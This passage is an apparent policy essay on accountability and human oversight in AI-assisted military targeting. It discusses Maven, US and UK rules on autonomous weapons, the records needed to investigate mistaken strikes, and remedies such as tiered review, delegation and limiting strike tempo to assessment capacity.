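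Few of these people are criminally liable. A war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, so an analyst who honestly believed an outdated record has usually not committed one. The military may still discipline the analyst for carelessness. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If the subordinates made an honest mistake, the doctrine does not apply, but commanders are still answerable for their own orders.

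Suing the vendor is also difficult. Since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, US courts have generally protected military vendors that built equipment to the government's reasonably precise specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of. A vendor might have a weaker defence if it knew that users expected the software to perform a check it did not perform, and said nothing.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer or program caused the error. If the attack was unlawful, the state owes reparation, but victims seldom have a court where they can claim it. If the attack was lawful but mistaken, payment is usually voluntary.

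### What the rules on autonomous weapons cover

The Pentagon's best-known rule on military AI, Directive 3000.09, does little to close these gaps because it governs weapons. The January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such systems must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target.

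The directive covers a drone that searches an area and attacks any launcher it recognises. Maven can recommend the same launcher, rank it and send the order to an artillery unit, but a person approves the strike and another system fires. Maven therefore counts as a decision support system and does not need the review that the directive requires for autonomous weapons, even if the person spends only a few seconds on the approval. In November 2026, states were deciding at a UN conference whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, which would leave Maven out too.

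The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy has a similar split. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A broader ethical principle requires human responsibility to be clearly established for any AI-enabled system, including decision support, throughout its life. The policy does not specify how long a person must look at a target or what evidence they must see.

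British targeting doctrine also separates whether a force could lawfully strike a target from whether it should, two questions that a single approval can blur. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a legal adviser who asks the first question and a policy adviser who asks the second. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the force. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell described such a decision to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010, he and another F-16 pilot were escorting a convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed them to bomb the buildings, but the convoy was not taking serious losses, so they held off. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later.

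Summers argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and will have to redesign it. Summers also argues that, before the systems are fully integrated, governments should agree on which judgements will be left to humans.

### The case for existing command responsibility

Many officers see no need for new rules on who answers for software. Commanders have always acted on information from other people and machines, and have remained responsible when an informant was mistaken or a radar was faulty. There is no obvious reason why an image model should change that. Esteban Burgos-Herrera, a Palantir engineer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a targeting decision is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, agrees that humans should remain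 accountable.

The best argument for holding the commander responsible is that it puts pressure on the person best able to prevent the next error. A commander can lower the tempo, make vetting mandatory, raise the threshold for approval, send a target back or switch off a tool that performs badly. Analysts and engineers can do few of these things. A separate system of liability for AI might weaken the pressure on commanders by giving them someone else to blame. It could also lead vendors to protect themselves by adding so many warnings that users ignore them.

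This argument is persuasive about where responsibility should lie, but it assumes that someone can find out what the commander knew and did. It also works less well for choices made above the commander, such as cutting the harm assessment staff. And "should have known" is a demanding test only if commanders face consequences for not knowing. A commander who receives no civilian harm assessments has less reason to suspect that the target list is faulty, and an investigator has less evidence that the commander should have suspected it.

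### Records of a decision

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped identify the targets. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military acknowledged killing him and sent his family a letter of condolence, but his brother said the family received no compensation.

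Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes two answers a spokesperson gave when reporters asked whether AI had contributed. The first was that an internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point. The second was that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second answer is right, the investigation's failure to find any indication of AI use is weak evidence that AI played no part. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target.

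To reconstruct such a decision, an investigator would need five records:

- The target data as they stood at the moment of approval, with the date of each piece of evidence. These would show whether a correction had arrived in time.
- The version and settings of each model, so that engineers could run it again on the same images. A newer version might give a different answer.
- What the screen displayed, including rankings and warnings. Without it, nobody can tell whether the officer overrode a warning or never saw one.
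- When the officer opened the file, which parts they looked at, and when they approved the target.
- The officer's reason for approving it, in their own words.

If the log shows that an officer approved a target 20 seconds after opening its file, without opening the only recent image, that is strong evidence that nobody checked the image at this stage. If the officer wrote "launcher at the north door in an image six hours old", an investigator can look at the same image and see whether the launcher is there.

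Software could collect the first four records automatically. A five-megabyte screenshot for each of 13,000 targets would take up 65 gigabytes, which fits on many phones. The fifth record, a reason for each approval, would take about five and a half hours of staff time in total for 1,000 approvals, at 20 seconds each. Officers may paste in stock phrases, or leave files open to make their reviews look longer in the log. Commanders may worry that detailed logs would help an enemy who stole them, or would make officers too cautious.

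The US military's imagery agency, NGA, has taken a small step in this direction by creating a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. If the label stayed with the target file, an investigator could at least establish that AI had been involved. Linking the files to civilian harm assessments would also allow a better comparison than the one in Somalia. Researchers would need roughly 700 strikes with AI and 700 comparable ones without it to detect a difference between one harmful strike in seven and one in five. The campaign against Iran had more than enough strikes, but the Pentagon has not published which of them used AI, and it abandoned the database that would have recorded the harm.

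## What could keep human judgement in step with the strikes?

Good records help investigators after a mistaken strike, but they don't give the staff more time to prevent one. Suppose a headquarters receives 600 proposed strikes in a day and has 25 qualified people working 12-hour shifts. If each review takes half an hour, the reviews use up all 300 staff-hours, leaving no time to assess the results. The headquarters could add people, let someone else decide, spend the hours differently, do more of the work in advance, or strike less.

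| Remedy | What it changes | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| More trained targeteers and assessors | Adds staff-hours | The US Air Force did this for damage analysts after Libya |
| Delegation to junior commanders | Shortens the wait for approval | In smaller wars, but not by European forces at hundreds of strikes a day |
| Automation with adjustable authority | Takes people out of some decisions | In use for air defence, mostly on paper for targets on the ground |
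| Tiered review | Moves hours to the riskiest targets | In part: US rules already send some high-risk strikes to senior officials |
| Rechecking target files | Moves work into peacetime | Thoroughly before Iraq in 2003, hurriedly before Iran in 2026 |
| Limiting strikes to assessment capacity | Lowers the tempo | On paper only |

### More trained people

On the invented day, 17 more assessors would be enough to examine all 600 results at 20 minutes each, if the images arrived. Smith wants every US air commander to have a plan for bringing in extra assessors during a war, and to rehearse assessment routinely beforehand. He would also make target development a main part of major exercises. He suggests that officers start their careers in a unit that drops bombs, then go on to the Joint Targeting School and an air operations centre.

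Training specialists has the best record of the six remedies. The evidence comes from the Air Force's training of damage analysts after Libya, but their next enemy was also easier to watch, which may explain part of their success. Forces can also share specialists. The Air Force's targeting centre produced 78% of the coalition's targeting materials for the Libya campaign, in which many allies had little capacity to produce their own. In a larger war, every headquarters might need such a centre's help at once.

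Experts take years to train and are easy to cut in peacetime. General Mark Welsh, a former Air Force chief of staff, blamed the slow start of the campaign against the Islamic State on staff cuts between 1992 and 2013. Skills also fade. In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026*, the UK government asks companies how occasional users of targeting software can stay competent as it keeps changing.

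Hart objects that hiring enough targeteers for a major war is impractical because there will be too much data. That is convincing for searching sensor data but less so for review, where the earlier queue calculation gave a need for dozens of extra people, not thousands. Trained staff also provide a reserve if the software fails. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that the force will be less able to cope with such a failure if leaders cut people because the software works well.

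### Letting junior commanders decide

Suppose a minister needs ten minutes to approve a strike. Approving 600 would take 100 hours. If only the 12 most sensitive targets go to the minister, those approvals take two hours, and officers lower down decide the rest.

In their RUSI study, Tollast and colleagues expect mid-level or even junior commanders to decide on most strikes in a war with hundreds of strikes a day, especially strikes against targets of opportunity. They consider this delegation unavoidable when there are so many strikes and the enemy is also disrupting communications with the capital.

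British ministers and officials resist this partly out of habit. In the campaigns after 2001, planners could spend weeks or months on an operation, and ministers grew used to close involvement. Ministers also have a political reason for caution, because if they delegate, they take the blame for deaths they had no chance to prevent. A defence official told the researchers that damage assessment is now "instantaneous on social media", so the public demands answers from ministers straight away.

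Tollast and colleagues think current British rules on who may approve a strike can handle delegation. They want ministers to accept more risk, or at least set more precise limits. Precise limits seem better because ministers still make the decisions, but before the war, when they have time to take advice. For example, they could forbid any strike within 200 metres of a working hospital unless they personally approve it.

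Delegation shortens the wait for approval but adds no analysts, and each headquarters that approves strikes needs legal advice and current data. The researchers expect some junior commanders to cause serious civilian harm or provoke the enemy into escalating. The rise in civilian deaths in Somalia after a similar delegation is only weak evidence of this, because too much else changed at the time.

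Tollast and colleagues also worry about coordination. Junior commanders have good reason to strike whoever is attacking them, but some evidence from Ukraine suggests that searching for drone crews can divert surveillance from supply hubs, which may be more important targets. Hundreds of sensible local decisions could therefore wear an enemy down without defeating it. Allies whose systems aren't connected may strike the same target twice, or one may attack a site that another has marked because a strike there could harm civilians.

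### Automation with adjustable authority

Hart would let software make some of the decisions. He proposes a "command rheostat", under which the authority needed for a strike would vary with the target and the situation. In a confrontation short of war, political controls would be very tight. During a major war, leaders would still control strikes that might provoke a nuclear response. But against enemy artillery or missile launchers, software could choose the weapon, supply the coordinates and direct the attack, possibly without any person involved. He argues that some of these targets must be hit faster than people can decide.

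Commanders already varied the controls on strikes in Libya, Iraq and Syria. By the 1980s, the US military had already fielded two air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, that could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched on that mode. Summers points out that automated air defences do this only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. Few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile, although Patriot batteries have misidentified friendly aircraft. Safe conditions are much harder to write for targets on the ground, where a launcher can resemble a fuel lorry and be parked beside a block of flats.

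Britain is building some of the infrastructure that Hart's proposal would need. Its Digital Targeting Web is a set of connected services that will link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the government announced £1 billion for it in 2025. The first elements are due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

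The Ministry of Defence has described the human role in two ways. Tollast and colleagues quote slides from a March 2026 industry event that list "automation by default, human by exception" as a strategic principle. The UK government's *Challenge Book* tells companies to assume automation but also requires that people stay in the loop and that AI only support their decisions.

The two descriptions are compatible if software moves the data by default and people still approve each strike, but they conflict if "by exception" means a person looks only when the software reports a problem. The file on the school in Minab listed the building as a military facility, and software that checked only whether the file was complete would not have flagged it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that tools for automatically detecting AI failures are generally not available yet, and that an image classifier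 can report high confidence even when it is wrong.

British policy still calls for meaningful human control, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that UK defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official said "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". In Ukraine, some drones can already choose their own targets when jamming cuts the link to the operator.

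The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the revision describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula takes a similar view in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, distinguishing between AI that supports the sequence from detection to strike and AI that controls it.

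### Can safeguards speed up strikes?

The team behind the Digital Targeting Web also stated on its slides that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues argue that this misunderstands the purpose of safeguards. A legal review or software test adds a step, which takes time even if a machine performs it. They compare the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Four technology and defence companies (Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales) funded the study, but its criticism of the slogan is not what one would expect from promotional material.

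A safeguard slows a single strike but could save some time over a whole campaign. If a five-minute check shows that a depot is empty, the force saves the weapon, the aircraft's flight and the assessment afterwards. Lawyers who agree rules for common cases before a war can also answer faster during it. But it is risky to make saving time a design requirement for safeguards, because a developer could take it as a reason to drop any check that slows the process, including one that would show that a target is a school.

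Many practitioners told the researchers that rigorous safeguards are an unacceptable risk when the enemy has none. Computer Weekly reported the opposite view from Chris Cole, director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, who said faster targeting decisions would erode oversight and inevitably mean more civilian casualties. Neither side has much data, and Tollast and colleagues found little detailed public evidence on whether checks in recent digital campaigns were sufficient.

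The UK's Digital Targeting Web could supply some evidence. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* (2025) criticised the initiative for having no end state or specific outcomes, and expected NATO's Steadfast Defender exercise in 2027 to show whether the web works. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* (November 2026) found strong foundations but a shortage of digital skills, and recommended exercises at a realistic scale. Organisers could time the strikes, plant false targets and count how many of those are approved for attack.

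### Long reviews and short reviews

Tiered review would set the length of each check by the risk to civilians, so a lorry carrying a missile in an empty desert would get less checking than a warehouse in a town. Suppose 120 of the 600 proposed strikes are near civilians and get 90 minutes each, while the other 480 are on isolated military equipment and get nine minutes each. The reviews take 180 + 72 = 252 hours instead of 300. The riskiest targets get three times as much review time as before, and 48 hours are left for assessing results.

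Parts of this system already exist. Under US rules, some strikes with a high risk of collateral damage go to the Secretary of Defense or the President, and Tollast and colleagues expect fewer sensor checks for remote targets. A fixed scale of reviews, with a set time for each tier, is still only an idea.

The weak point of tiered review is the choice of tier. If the software assigns tiers from the target file, a target with an outdated file gets a short review when it needs a long one. A system that relied on the recorded function would probably have given the Minab school a short review, though a recent image or a population map might have led to a long one. Someone under pressure to approve more targets shouldn't choose the tier either. A civilian harm specialist could choose it instead, using data from outside the target file, and assign a long review if those data are missing or old.

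Distance from housing is not enough to place a target in the short tier. Tollast and colleagues give the example of mobile phone masts, which may guide enemy drones but also serve civilians and friendly troops. A mast on an empty hill may look like a short-tier target, but destroying it could cut off a town's ambulance service.

Some targets will still be put in the wrong tier. If 2% of the 480 short-tier targets belong in the long tier, about ten a day get nine minutes of review instead of 90. The staff could give long reviews to a random 5% of the short tier, or 24 targets, which would take 32 of the 48 spare hours. That would catch about one misplaced target every two days. These reviews would prevent few errors, but over several weeks they would show how common the errors are.

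An enemy would also adapt. If isolated vehicles get only nine minutes of review, decoys in the desert become more attractive. The enemy may also move real launchers into towns to slow the reviews, which would put more civilians at risk.

### Refreshing the target files

Staff can do much of the checking on fixed targets before a war. Smith wants commanders and the US intelligence agencies to prioritize keeping the main target database current. This would take few staff. Checking 5,000 files once a year, at half an hour each, takes 2,500 hours, or the work of about two people. Checking them every three months takes six or seven people. Difficult cases and fresh images would add to this, but even a staff ten times as large would cost little compared with a war.

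An annual check against new images would have given staff about ten chances to notice the school in Minab after it got its own entrances. It would also have shortened the rush before the attack. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. They did in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. So some form of recheck took place but did not stop the strike, and a useful recheck has to include new evidence.

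Peacetime checks go out of date. A family can move into an empty barracks on the second day of a war, so the staff need to check the target again shortly before the strike. For a fixed target, they might compare the latest image with the one in the file and send any change to an analyst. That takes sensor time that other teams want for finding launchers, and an image of the roof will not show a family inside. If the check comes after planners have assigned aircraft and tankers, cancelling the target may waste the mission unless they have another target ready.

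The main obstacle to keeping target records current is probably a lack of attention. Updating thousands of records that may never be used is dull work, and no one notices the mistaken strikes it prevents. In the Libya campaign, planners learned that records had been neglected only when they opened them and found they were 20 years old. Software can warn staff that a record is old, but commanders bypassed such warnings before the strikes on Iran, according to CNN's sources. A stricter rule would block strikes on any fixed target without recent evidence until a named commander gives a reason to proceed.

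Updating files helps little with mobile targets, because a file can describe how a missile brigade operates but not where its launchers will be on a particular night.

### Striking only as fast as results come in

A force could also limit its strikes to the number it can assess. Smith's account of needless reattacks over Kosovo supports such a limit, though neither he nor any armed force appears to have proposed one openly. On the invented day, a half-hour review and a 20-minute assessment take 50 minutes per strike, so 300 staff-hours are enough for 360 strikes, and the other 240 proposed strikes wait. The table compares this limit with tiered review, assuming that reviewers approve every proposal.

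| | Tiered review | Limit tied to assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes carried out | 600 | 360 |
| Hours spent on review | 252 | 180 |
| Hours spent on assessment | 48 | 120 |
| Results assessed | 144 | 360 |
| Results unknown | 456 | 0 |
| Targets waiting | 0 | 240 |

If 80% of strikes succeed, the force destroys 480 targets that day under tiered review and 288 under the limit. This is a large military advantage for tiered review, but it leaves the commander not knowing what happened to 456 targets. If the force strikes all of them again to be safe, about 365 weapons will hit targets it has already destroyed. Under the limit, the staff know which 72 strikes failed and can plan to strike only those targets again. Combining the two remedies would allow almost 400 strikes a day, all of them assessed.

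The best argument against a limit is that the enemy can keep firing missiles while the attacker reviews targets. Every launcher left alone for a day may fire at a city or an airbase. The limit is workable if few targets are this urgent. If 60 of the 600 targets are launchers preparing to fire, the force can strike those first and still have room for 300 others. If 500 are, the limit leaves 140 of them free to fire, which no sensible commander would accept. In Iran, about one strike in 30 was on missile storage and systems, so urgent launchers alone could not have justified the overall tempo. But air defences and ships at sea may be just as urgent, and a surprise attack loses much of its value if it is spread over several days.

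A strict limit would also make the pace of strikes depend on the weather. Two days of cloud could hide the results and stop the campaign, and an enemy could try to do the same with smoke. Automated assessment would raise the limit, but only as far as the staff can trust the software's error rates to hold in a new war.

The limit can sometimes be high. POST cites the Ukrainian government's statement that its Delta system supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025. Many of Ukraine's drone crews film their own strikes, but long-range missiles and satellite-guided bombs often have no crew watching the impact. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed that US forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. The number of those strikes whose results had been assessed by the end of the four days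 is not public.

A more practical version would cap the number of unassessed strikes instead of the daily total. With a cap of 1,000, the force in the example could carry out all 600 strikes on each of the first two days, leaving 912 unassessed, and would have to slow down on the third. Strikes on launchers preparing to fire would be exempt. The commander would have to keep that exemption narrow, because a staff under pressure can justify calling almost any target urgent.
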